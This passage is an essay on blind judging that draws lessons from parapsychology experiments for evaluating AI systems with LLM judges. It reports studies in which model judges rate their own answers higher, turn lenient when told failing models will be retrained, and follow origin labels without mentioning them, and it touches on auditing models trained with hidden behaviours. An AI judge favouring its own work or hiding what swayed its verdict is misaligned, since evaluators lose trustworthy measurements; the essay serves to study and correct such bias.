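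In the extreme case, this would be enough for a perfect score. Suppose a participant has no information about any current target but always avoids describing places she has already seen. The judge can rule out the first eight places for the ninth transcript, so it must belong to the ninth. For the eighth transcript, the judge can rule out the first seven places, and the ninth is already taken, so it must belong to the eighth. The judge can match the remaining transcripts the same way, working back to the first.

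Real participants won't avoid earlier targets so consistently, and no study cited here measured how large the effect was at SRI. Palmer thought it was probably small because the pool contained more than 100 places, many of them alike. The National Academies chapter rejects this and calls the flaw fatal. The chapter is right that the size of the pool doesn't matter, since the judge compares only the nine places that became targets, but similarity does matter. If two of the nine targets were churches, a participant who avoided churches after the first would make the second harder to match.

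In Psi Encyclopedia, Kennedy gives a recent example from the 2025 study that used AI to score psychic trials. The participant saw the target after each trial and worried that some of his responses were too similar to earlier targets and would be difficult to judge. Replacing a human judge with a model doesn't solve this problem, because the cue is already in the response.

Editing doesn't help either, since there is no phrase to delete. Researchers have to change the design:

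- They can use a new judging set for each trial, as Kennedy recommends.
- They can withhold feedback until the end of the series. Roe, Cooper and colleagues, in *Performance at a Precognitive Remote Viewing Task, with and without Ganzfeld Stimulation*, note that this may discourage participants.
- They can have many participants do one trial each, although remote-viewing researchers have often preferred to work with a few people they consider talented.
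- They can judge the trials in the order they took place and forbid the judge to change a verdict after starting the next one.

The experimenter who sits with the participant must not know the earlier targets either, because that person's questions can have the same effect.

An agent that remembers earlier targets can rule them out when it answers, which a language model can't do if it answers each question in a new session. Suppose researchers train a different one of four hidden behaviours into each of four models, and tell the same auditing agent the correct answer after each report. By the fourth report, the agent can name the remaining behaviour without examining the model. To prevent this, the researchers can clear the agent's memory between reports, or draw each model's behaviour from all four and allow repeats.

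### Traces on the target

Cues can also be on the target itself. In early telepathy experiments, the sender might hold a printed picture for half an hour and leave a crease or fingerprint on it. A receiver who later saw that picture beside three untouched decoys could pick it out without psychic ability. Researchers dealt with these handling cues by using duplicate sets, one for the sender and a clean one for judging. Computer displays have mostly removed the problem, though critics raised a related worry about film clips that the automated ganzfeld system had played many times.

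Photographs can cause a similar problem. In a remote-viewing experiment in Chicago, Brenda Dunne and John Bisaha gave judges photographs that the visiting experimenter had taken at each site, along with her notes. If it was raining that day, the participant might mention rain and the photograph might show wet streets. Dunne and Bisaha checked the photographs and transcripts and found no such cues, but Palmer points out that they didn't mention checking the notes.

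Marilyn Schlitz and Elmar Gruber tested the effect of giving judges notes. Schlitz, in Detroit, described places that Gruber was visiting in Rome. Five judges who had Gruber's notes on the sites matched her descriptions to the sites so well that the odds of doing so by chance were about 5 in a million. Two new judges without the notes also did better than chance, but the odds were just under 2 in 1,000. Some of that difference could come from having fewer and different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes.

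An AI evaluator can leave traces in the same way. Suppose the real reference answer comes from a database and has curly quotation marks, while the decoys come from a script and have straight ones. If the responses drew on the same database, their punctuation will match the reference. Exporting the reference, decoys and responses again through one program serves the same purpose as a duplicate set, because it gives them all the same encoding, punctuation and file name format.

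### What a model's answer reveals

Model outputs contain many other cues. Some are easy to remove, but others are difficult to separate from the answer.

| Cue | Example | Possible remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | A model's name in the judge's prompt | Use random letters | None |
| Self-identification | The answer names the company that made the model | Delete the phrase | Small, unless the question was about the model |
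| Length | One system writes three times as much | Set one word limit beforehand | May exclude useful detail |
| Formatting | Headings, bold text and tables | Convert to plain text | Tables become harder to read |
| Visible reasoning | Working shown before the answer | Show only the answer | The judge can't check the steps |
| Characteristic style | Favourite openings and turns of phrase | Have one model rewrite every answer | May change the content |

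Removing the name may not make an answer anonymous. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) cites earlier research that linked models' preference for their own writing to their ability to recognise it. An evaluator can test whether the judge recognises the systems by giving it unlabelled answers and asking which system wrote each one. If there are four systems and the judge is right far more than 25% of the time, replacing their names with letters has not hidden which system wrote each answer.

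### Judges that use labels without mentioning them

Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether leaving in a label of each text's origin affects AI judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. They judged 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The researchers added a sentence about each text's origin, then swapped the two sentences between the texts and left everything else the same.

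In one test, the sentences said that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The table shows how often each judge chose the first text.

| Judge and material | First text labelled 2025 | First text labelled 1950 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
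| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Author labels also affected the models' choices. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when the labels credited it to a human expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were swapped. With the stories, Gemini chose the first text 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% when they were swapped.

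The larger differences are hard to dismiss, because a 30-point difference means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. The smaller ones are much weaker evidence, since a 4-point difference could come from as few as four pairs. The study also didn't test a meaningless label for comparison, so we can't tell how much adding a sentence would have changed the verdicts regardless of what it said.

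A judge might reasonably prefer newer explanations, since a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. That might be why the date mattered more for explanations than for stories. But a judge that takes the date into account should say so. In the results, none of the judges' reasons mentioned a label (the abstract says "almost never"). They cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead. Nobody could have detected the effect from the reasons alone, so evaluators have to test for a cue by changing it and seeing whether the verdict changes.

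Both of those judges are now old. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language-model judges, five of them from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In one test, they labelled the worse answer with the name of a strong model, such as GPT-5.6, and the better one with the name of a weak model, such as Llama-2-7B. In other tests, they added a fake citation or a sentence saying that most people preferred one answer.

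All eight typed decision models were biased, each in three to eight of the twelve tests, and several favoured the answer with the famous name. They were more biased than the 2026 language models. Every judge's prompt included instructions to ignore the assistants' names and the length of the answers, so telling a judge to ignore a cue is not a reliable substitute for removing it.

### How to run a cue-only test

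Marks's test of the Hammid transcripts can be adapted for an AI evaluation. The adaptation is simplest for a matching task, such as deciding which of four hidden behaviours an auditor's report describes.

1. Before looking at any verdicts, list the details that should not affect them. These might include labels, file names, dates, length, formatting and stock phrases.
2. Make a cue sheet for each report that contains only those details. It might say "file 3 of 4, October 11, 900 words, six headings". Leave out everything the report says about the model's behaviour.
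3. Give a judge the cue sheets and everything else that the real judge receives, in the same order. Hammid's dates would have been much less useful without the map.
4. Require the judge to choose one of the four behaviours for every cue sheet, and compare the hit rate with 25%.
5. Remove the cues from the full reports and have a new judge assess them. Whoever does the editing must not know which behaviour is the real one.

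Here are some invented results from 200 reports.

| What the judge sees | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 90 | 45% |
| Cue sheets | 70 | 35% |
| Reports without the cues | 76 | 38% |
| Expected by chance | 50 | 25% |

The 35% in the second row shows that the materials leak the answer. The third row is a better measure of what the content of the reports contributes, which is 13 points above chance. Subtracting 35% from 45% would understate this as 10 points, because some reports could be matched from either the cues or the content, and the subtraction credits all of those to the cues.

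A result of 25% on the cue sheets is reassuring but doesn't prove that there are no cues, because the evaluator may have left one off the list or the judge may have missed a pattern. The evaluator can catch patterns that a judge overlooks by training a simple classifier on some of the cue sheets and testing it on the rest, as Bagaria and colleagues did when they predicted verdicts from the rubric alone.

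In a quality task there is no hidden behaviour to find, so the cue-only judge tries to predict which answer the real judge preferred. The evaluator can get a baseline by shuffling the cue sheets among the cases and repeating the predictions. A high score is harder to interpret than in a task with hidden behaviour. If the real judge usually prefers the longer answer, it may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may contain more of what the user needs.

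The next step is to change one cue at a time, and Lukassen and colleagues have a good design for this. They send each original prompt twice, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. To use invented figures, if 12% of verdicts change when a fake citation is added and 4% change when the same prompt is repeated, the citation accounts for roughly 8 percentage points. They also add a neutral note saying that the author is a software engineer, to measure the effect of adding any note at all. And they put some cues on the better answer as well as the worse one. A judge biased against citations would look unbiased if the citation were only ever on the worse answer, because its bias would lead to the right verdict.

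### When length and format are part of the answer

Removing most cues is easy to justify in a matching task, since headings don't make a report more correct about which behaviour is hidden. In a quality task, however, someone who asks for a comparison of five laptops may well want a table, and an answer about Japan may be longer because it covers business cards and seating. An evaluator who removes the table or cuts the answer to a fixed length would then penalise something useful.

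Padding answers is one way to separate length from content. Lukassen and colleagues compared a judge's verdicts on answers before and after GPT-4-Turbo had padded them. If an answer starts to win once it is padded, the judge is rewarding length itself. The evaluator can still credit answers that are long for a good reason.

Changes of style are harder to interpret. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with a version in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Much of this drop is probably due to bias, but the judge may sometimes have been right to change its verdict. Both answers in each pair were meant to be equally correct and complete, and the better one differed only in being clearer and more coherent. Rewriting a mathematical solution in a frightened or angry voice could easily make it less clear.

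Rewriting every answer in one neutral style creates the same difficulty. The rewriting model may drop a qualification or correct a mistake. If an answer gives a total of $295 and the rewritten version gives the correct $280, the judge will grade the rewriter's arithmetic. A strong rewriter would help weak systems most, which would make the differences between systems look smaller than they are.

Parapsychologists had this problem with human editors and translators. Tart knew the matches when he edited Price's transcripts, and Gruber, who had visited the sites in Rome, helped to translate Schlitz's descriptions into Italian. In a later experiment, Schlitz and a different colleague used an editor who did not know the matches. An evaluator should likewise give a rewriting model one answer at a time, without the reference answer or the name of the system that wrote it. The evaluator can also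 plant some errors before the rewrite and check that they are still there afterwards.

Evaluators can also grade each answer twice, once as the system wrote it and once in plain text. If system A leads by ten points with its original formatting but only two in plain text, most of its lead probably comes from presentation. Whether presentation should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and the evaluator should decide before seeing the scores. A company choosing a model to write customer emails will care about it, but a researcher who wants to know which model answers tax law questions more accurately may not.

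Evaluators can avoid much of the editing by asking every system for plain text of a similar length. But the test then measures how well the systems write under those instructions, which may differ from how well they write for users.

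## Choosing judges and keeping them blind

The dates in Pat Price's transcripts helped Arthur Hastings only because SRI had told him the order of the visits. An evaluator therefore has to control what the judge knows as well as what the materials contain. A blind judge must not know which item is the target, but other knowledge can also affect a verdict.

### What to keep from the judge

| Kind of knowledge | How an LLM judge might get it |
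|---|---|
| The target | A reference answer, or criteria based on one |
| The author of the response | A model's name, or a familiar style |
| The experimental condition | A file name such as "after_training" |
| Earlier outcomes | Example verdicts, or average scores |
| The hoped-for result | An explanation of what the study should show |
| The consequences of the verdict | A warning that failing models will be retrained |

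Published prompts commonly reveal the target and some earlier verdicts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) print a typical prompt for rubric grading in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The prompt shows the judge the conversation, one criterion and an example of a sentence that fails a criterion, but doesn't name the model that wrote the response. For medical conversations, the prompt also omits each criterion's weight in the final score.

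Decoys can hide the target in a matching task, but in a quality task the judge often needs the reference answer.

Hiding the author's name is easy and worthwhile, since Marioriyad and colleagues found that source labels change verdicts. It is easier to forget to hide the experimental condition. Suppose a team wants to know whether training has made a model less flattering. A judge who can tell which responses came after training may read the same polite sentence as tact in one set and flattery in the other. The team can prevent this by giving the files random names and shuffling both sets together.

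A language model in a new session doesn't remember its earlier verdicts as a human judge would, but evaluators can undo this advantage by putting example verdicts in the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this on two video question-answering benchmarks. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted about 82% of the answers, which was 27 percentage points more than with balanced examples on one benchmark and 16 more on the other. An equal skew toward rejection did not make the judge stricter than human raters. Balancing the examples or leaving them out is safest.

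A judge who knows the hoped-for result may exaggerate their ratings. In one form of this, which parapsychologists call "going for broke," a judge who feels sure which picture is the target raises its rating to make the hit look better. One researcher suggested not telling judges that they were assessing ESP data. Similarly, someone evaluating an AI can ask judges "Does the response agree with the user's claim?" without telling them that the study tests a new way to reduce flattery.

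An LLM judge can become more lenient when it is told the consequences of its verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) compared three judge models' verdicts with and without this information in the prompt. With it, they were more lenient in at least 58 of 72 comparisons. Where they had been detecting unsafe responses, the detection rate fell by 7 to 30% of its original value. If false alarms have serious consequences, the evaluator can choose a stricter threshold after the judge has finished, without mentioning those consequences in the prompt.

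### Participants who judge themselves

Parapsychologists have disagreed about whether participants should judge their own sessions. In *A Survey of Free-Response Judging Practices*, Milton found 57 studies with at least one independent judge, 20 of which used only one such judge. A few independent judges can apply the same standards to every session, and training them is easier than training every participant. They also have less stake in a hit. The main argument for self-judging is that only the participant knows what she experienced. She may have pictured a lighthouse but mentioned only "a tall shape".

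A 1979 ganzfeld study by Sondow compared the options over 60 sessions, where chance predicts 15 hits.

| Judge | Material | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | Transcripts | 15 |
| Independent judges | Transcripts and the participants' personal associations | 23 |
| Participants | Their own sessions | 30 |

Two experienced judges shared the independent judging, and neither saw the same session both with and without the associations, so the improvement from 15 to 23 didn't come from reading a transcript twice. That improvement and the gap between 23 and 30 could each be due to chance, but the gap between 15 and 30 is much harder to explain by chance.

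The 30 hits are ambiguous because participants could use more than their memories when judging. For example, an unintended hint from the experimenter or a crease the sender left on the picture could help them choose the target, even if their descriptions contained no information about it. Nothing in Milton's account suggests that this happened in Sondow's study, but a self-judged score can't rule it out. Even if telepathy is real, participants might have recognised the target when they saw it without having described it. The score combines all of these possible effects with the participants' skill as judges. The independent judges' 15 hits are a better measure of what a stranger could learn from the transcripts.

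Other results don't consistently favour participants. In a 1966 dream study, independent judges did better than the participant, with or without extra material. In a 1972 study, where chance predicted one hit in eight, judges got two from dream transcripts alone and five after they also read interviews with the dreamer. By then they had already judged the same dreams once, so practice may have helped.

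Adding a participant's associations is a reasonable compromise, as long as someone who doesn't know the target collects them before the participant sees the judging set. Otherwise she may tailor them to her favourite picture in the set. An evaluator can treat a vague AI report the same way. If an auditing model writes that another model is "sometimes too agreeable", someone who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can ask the auditing model for examples before it sees the four possible behaviours. The judge then gets the report and the answers.

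### A judge who knew the participants

An independent judge can also know the participants well. The SRI remote-viewing programme later moved to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which ran ten experiments from 1992 to 1994. Hyman (1995) reviewed these experiments alongside the statistician Jessica Utts, who thought they supported psychic ability. In *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, he objected that Edwin May, the principal investigator, had apparently been the only judge in all the free-response experiments.

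May's reason was that he knew how each participant tended to describe things. If a participant often said "bridge" for any object on water, May could allow for that when looking for a match. Hyman replied that the judge should arguably not know who the participant is, and that scientists would be reluctant to accept results that depended on one person's ability. Utts also thought it important to get the results with different judges.

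May's reason has some merit. If he didn't know the targets and the draw was random, knowing a participant's habits could only help him find information that was there. But with one judge, nobody can tell whether the results depend on him, and any leak to him could affect every experiment. May could have written down what he knew before the trials ("says 'bridge' for anything on water") and given the notes to other judges.

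### Eighty-six trials judged again

Having other people judge the same trials is the simplest way to find out how much a result depends on the judge. Katz, Grgić and colleagues (2021), in *Associative Remote Viewing Projects*, did this with 86 attempts to predict sports results and financial markets. In each trial, the organiser assigns a different photograph to each of two possible outcomes. A participant describes the photograph she will see after the event. The judge compares her description with both photographs, then either predicts an outcome or passes.

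Six new judges working alone and two pairs assessed all 220 transcripts without knowing who had produced them or how the events had turned out. With the original verdict, each trial then had nine verdicts. All nine agreed on only six of the 86 trials, and eight of the nine agreed on another 17.

The judges were unanimous on only six trials, but nine people who guessed independently, and passed as often as these judges did, would probably not agree unanimously on even one. The judges must have been responding to some of the same things in the transcripts and photographs, but those things didn't help them predict the outcomes. When they made a prediction, the new individual judges were right 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the pairs did no better than the individuals.

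The original judges were right in 31 of 48 predictions (65%). They knew the participants, sometimes chose photographs to suit a participant's interests, and learned the outcome of earlier trials. These could be real advantages of the kind May described. But the difference between the original and new judges was only borderline statistically significant, and the researchers had picked two of the five series for their hit rates, one high and one low. Igor Grgić, one of the researchers, was also the original judge in 78 of the 86 trials, so a comparison by an outside team would be more convincing.

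One judge who worked in a pair admitted that she sometimes gave in to her partner to avoid conflict. Pairs can prevent this by recording separate verdicts before they talk.

Judges can also disagree with themselves. Katz and colleagues describe an earlier project in which three biologists scored remote-viewing sessions and the organisers lost the score sheets. The biologists scored everything again about a month later, and then the original sheets turned up. All three had changed some answers, and one had changed as many as half. An evaluator can check for this by giving each judge some responses twice.

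Training may help judges agree. In a 1984 study that Milton describes, eight judges rated how likely a psychic's statements were to be true of anyone. During training, they rated one statement separately, discussed their differences and moved on to the next. Afterwards, the average ratings of two groups of four correlated at between 0.66 and 0.93. Nobody measured their agreement before the training, so it is unclear how much the discussions improved it.

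### Models that grade their own answers

A model that grades its own answers is much like a participant who judges her own session. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested self-grading with eight recent models and 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The answers came in random order, without the models' names. The average ranks below follow from the study's win rates and rank differences.

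| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other seven gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

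Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Any one model might be right about its own answers while the other seven are wrong, but all eight can't be right, because the places from 1 to 8 add up to 36 and the places the models gave their own answers add up to only about 27. Claude Opus 5's difference could hardly have been larger, because the other models already ranked its answers second on average.

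Hiding the names made little difference to self-preference, which averaged 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them on a subset of 200 questions. The models must be responding to something in the answers, perhaps the style or the choice of evidence. Removing the rubric didn't reduce self-preference either.

A model's scores can hide its preference for its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models scored them, presumably because it scored all answers harshly. Yet it ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing ones.

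Precise criteria don't prevent self-preference. Pombal and colleagues had twelve models judge whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then checked the verdicts against the real results. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if GPT-5, rather than an unrelated model, had written it. A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers also grouped the programs by how difficult they were to judge. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the groups where GPT-5 had failures to judge. Because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, the problem is smaller than these ratios suggest. Some of the other models showed little or no self-preference in this experiment.

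The researchers had no program to check verdicts on medical conversations, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. After they adjusted for GPT-5's general leniency, it still scored itself over 4 points out of 100 too high, which is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

### Judges from the same family

Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. The table shows the average score that answers from two of these families received in paired comparisons, counting a win as 100% and a tie as 50%.

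| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Judges from the other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Compared with the other judges, Qwen and Yi favoured their own families equally. The difference from the other judges was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The first column of percentages alone makes Qwen look biased and Yi look fair, but Qwen's answers were better, and the other judges preferred them too.

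Familiarity may be part of the reason. On average, each word-piece of an answer was about twice as predictable to a judge when the answer came from a model in the judge's own family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the measured family effect by 61%. But the same training could make a model both write in a certain way and rate that way of writing highly, so this doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

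### One model in three roles

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. One of the 21, the Brazilian model Sabiá-4, also turned the official answers into lists of criteria and graded every response against them. Its maker, Maritaca AI, provided free credits for the grading, and some of the researchers are affiliated with the company. Sabiá-4 scored 8.60 out of 10, and the best model scored 9.10.

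The researchers disclosed all of this and described the overlap as a threat to validity. They thought it was not serious because the criteria came from official answers and two people had checked a sample of the grading. Sabiá-4 agreed with one of these people on 89.5% of verdicts and with the other on 87%, while the two people agreed with each other on 94.5%.

The official answers limit how far the criteria could favour Sabiá-4, but they don't affect how leniently it grades its own responses. The human check covered 200 verdicts on five models, or about 40 per model, which is too few to show whether Sabiá-4 is more lenient toward its own. If a judge makes mistakes in about 10% of verdicts, an 80% chance of detecting five extra points of leniency would take roughly 700 verdicts on its own responses and 700 on other models' responses. Even a smaller difference would matter here, because Sabiá-4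 was only 0.23 points behind fifth place.

None of this shows that Sabiá-4's score is too high, and it could even be too low. The researchers could find out by grading everything again with an unrelated model. This needn't be expensive, since grading all 21 models with Sabiá-4 cost about $83.

### What a panel can fix

Many evaluators combine several judges by majority vote or averaging, which works well against self-preference. If one of eight judges ranks its own answer 2.94 places too high and the other seven are fair, the average moves by only 0.37 places. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families, self-preference fell but did not disappear.

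A panel doesn't reduce a bias that all its members share. If each of nine judges gives long answers three extra points, the average score for those answers is also three points too high.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

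*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Giving better judges more weight hardly helped. Neither did keeping only one judge from each model family, partly because some of the strongest correlations were between models from different companies, such as Claude and Gemini.

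Many of these sentences were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority of people. But the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The models are now at least about a year old, and choosing a label is simpler than grading an essay, so the exact figure may not apply to current judges of open-ended text. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that using judges from different model families did not make their errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

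Agreement between judges can be misleading if they share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. The ratings came from 151 people and three LLM judges, none of which rated models from its own developer. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The LLM judges may share an idea of a good assistant with the models they rate. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from 25 models and a single test that was barely significant. But if the bias exists, human ratings might reveal it, while adding another LLM judge probably won't.

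### Dividing the work in a small team

Two people can keep most of these roles apart if a script draws the targets and keeps the key.

| Step | Who does it | What they must not know |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria, judging prompt and analysis plan | Person A | Any of the responses |
| Draw targets, shuffle the responses and replace names with random codes | A script | |
| Remove cues and run the judges | Person B | The target, author and condition |
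| Grade every response | Two or more models from developers with no model in the comparison | Everything in the first table that the task doesn't require |
| Grade a sample by hand | Person A and an outsider, separately | The key and the models' verdicts |
| Open the key and calculate the results | Person A, after Person B has locked the verdicts | |

If a model helps write the criteria, it should not be one of the models being compared, or closely related to one. The outsider matters because Person A knows what result the team hopes for. The hand-graded sample should include many responses from any model the team suspects a judge might favour.

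If every good judge comes from a developer with a model in the comparison, the team can stop each judge from grading models from its own family, as Contreras did for each developer. But the models then have different judges, and a model with the strictest ones will look worse. Subtracting each judge's average score from the scores it gives partly corrects for this, as long as the judges grade responses of similar quality.

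The team should also publish the results for each judge separately. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of paired comparisons had a different outcome than with a balanced panel. If two models swap ranks when the team removes one judge, the evaluation hasn't established which is better.

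## Choosing between hits, ranks, ratings and checklists

A blind judge still has to turn an opinion about a match into a number, and some methods lose more information than others. Parapsychologists have mostly asked judges to pick the best match, rank the items, or rate each one.

### Four sessions scored three ways

In this invented example, four receivers each take part in one ganzfeld session. The target is always a waterfall, and the decoys are always an airfield, a violin and a courtroom. The judge rates how well each item fits what the receiver said, from 1 to 100.

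| Session | Waterfall (target) | Airfield | Violin | Courtroom | Rank of target | Direct hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 41 | 40 | 12 | 8 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | 10 | 5 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 5 | 75 | 40 | 30 | 4 | no |

Counting direct hits scores sessions 1 and 2 the same, although the judge in session 2 could hardly choose between the waterfall and the airfield. It also scores the near miss in session 3 the same as the complete failure in session 4. Ranks distinguish session 3 from session 4, but only the ratings distinguish session 1 from session 2.

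In the Psi Encyclopedia, Kennedy notes that researchers usually tell judges not to give two items the same rating. Researchers can then convert the ratings into ranks and the ranks into hits, but they can't recover the ratings from the hits. This is a good reason to collect ratings, as long as researchers decide beforehand which of the three to analyse.

Ratings have drawbacks, though. The formula used to combine them can change which session scores higher. If it subtracts the average decoy rating from the target's, session 3 beats session 2 by 40 points to 21. If it subtracts the highest decoy rating, session 3 loses by −5 to 1. Judges can also "go for broke" by pushing a favourite from 70 to 95, which changes its rating but not its rank. Kennedy points out that hits and ranks have standard statistical tests, while researchers have to evaluate ratings by simulation.

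Kennedy doubts that ranks and ratings are worth the extra effort in psychic research. They are more sensitive only if a near miss contains some information about the target, and he thinks it debatable whether psychic perception would work that way. The assumption is much safer for AI outputs, because an auditing model that nearly identifies a hidden behaviour has probably noticed something relevant.

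### Three ways to compare a description with a target

Milton surveyed 85 free-response studies from 1964 to 1987 and distinguished three kinds of judging. Suppose a receiver says, "Rushing water, very loud. A grey bird. I feel cold."

- In holistic judging, the judge considers the whole description and gives the waterfall one overall rating, such as 80 out of 100.
- In item-by-item judging, which Milton calls atomistic, the judge rates each statement against the waterfall. The water might get 4 out of 4, the noise 3, the bird 0 and the cold 2.
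- In coded judging, someone answers a fixed list of questions about both the description and the picture, such as "Is there water?" and "Are there people?", and counts how often the answers agree.

Item-by-item judging and coded lists catch different mistakes. Judging each item reveals that the grey bird was wrong, but not that the receiver failed to mention the tourists at the railing. With a coded list, judges can catch the missing tourists if the list has a question about people, but they will miss the bird unless it also has one about animals.

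Holistic scales were the most common, appearing in 52 studies. They had between 4 and 101 points, and only 14 of the 52 reports clearly said that the points had labels. Sixteen studies used item-by-item ratings, and none measured whether judges agreed on them, though a 1968 study gave reason to check. In that study, two untrained judges used a labelled three-point scale to rate how likely statements were to be true of a person. They gave the same rating only 49% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if both had chosen evenly at random.

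Milton suspected that scales with very few points are too coarse, while long ones demand finer distinctions than judges can make reliably.

### Milton's ideal judge

Milton also described what a perfect judge would do with each statement in a description. The judge would first rate how well it matches the target, then raise that rating according to five other considerations:

1. how rarely participants say such things
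2. how rarely such things appear in the pool of targets
3. how likely this kind of impression is to be psychic, if research shows, for example, that bizarre images are more accurate than ordinary ones
4. how often participants are right about this feature of a target, such as whether it contains people
5. how often this type of match, such as a match of shape or of emotion, turns out to be informative

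Adding up the results would give the score for the session.

The two rules about rarity follow from arithmetic. The chance of a coincidental match is the chance that the participant mentions something, multiplied by the chance that the target contains it. In an invented example, if 60% of participants mention water and 30% of the pictures contain it, 18% of sessions will have a match on water by luck. If 2% mention a violin and 1% of the pictures contain one, a violin match will happen by luck only once in 5,000 sessions, so it is far stronger evidence. Milton notes that the white noise in ganzfeld sessions often makes people think of waterfalls, beaches and aeroplanes, so a match on any of these deserves less credit than it would in an experiment without the noise.

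Some experimenters told judges to give rare matches more weight, but few worked out which matches were rare. The exceptions included studies of mediums, in which researchers gave a statement less weight the more people the medium had applied it to.

The other three rules need evidence that parapsychologists didn't have. Several studies found that bizarre or surprising images scored above chance, but when Milton tested a wide range of categories in 1987, none gave a significant result. Researchers also gave judges contradictory advice, with some putting literal matches first and others telling judges to expect matches of shape or association instead. One team sensibly measured which kinds of statement were accurate in half of its data, then used the results to weight statements in the other half. Using the same data for both steps would have rewarded statements that matched by luck.

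Few studies reported giving judges much guidance. Only 4% of the studies with independent judges, or about two studies, reported giving them full instructions with detailed examples of the different types of match. Of the 47 studies whose judges had no relevant experience, 12 reported giving them any instructions. Milton cautions that some researchers may have instructed their judges without reporting it.

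It isn't clear how much instructions would have helped. Palmer and two colleagues found that participants who judged without instructions scored below chance, while two fully instructed judges scored above it. They then gave the material, without instructions, to two more judges, who did almost as well as the instructed pair. But both had discussed free-response judging in Palmer's graduate class some months earlier.

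### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research laboratory (PEAR), which was separate from Honorton's ganzfeld laboratory, developed coded judging that looks much like a modern rubric. *Information and Uncertainty in Remote Perception Research* (Dunne and Jahn, 2003) describes 653 formal remote-viewing trials from about 25 years of work, including Dunne's early trials in Chicago.

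The laboratory wanted to depend less on human judges. When five people rejudged 27 of the Chicago transcripts, they ranked about half consistently. The ranks for the others varied so much that the original matches were probably arbitrary.

PEAR's participants first described the place another person was visiting in their own words, then answered 30 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it was indoors, contained water or was noisy. The visitor answered the same questions, and a computer compared the two sets of answers. To find out what score to expect by chance, the laboratory also compared every description with all the places it wasn't about.

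In the trials up to 1983, descriptions agreed with the wrong place on an average of just under 17 of the 30 questions. In the 227 formal trials, they agreed with the right place on an average of just over 18. Nearly all of that raw score came from answers that would have fitted other places too, so without this baseline the descriptions would have seemed fairly good.

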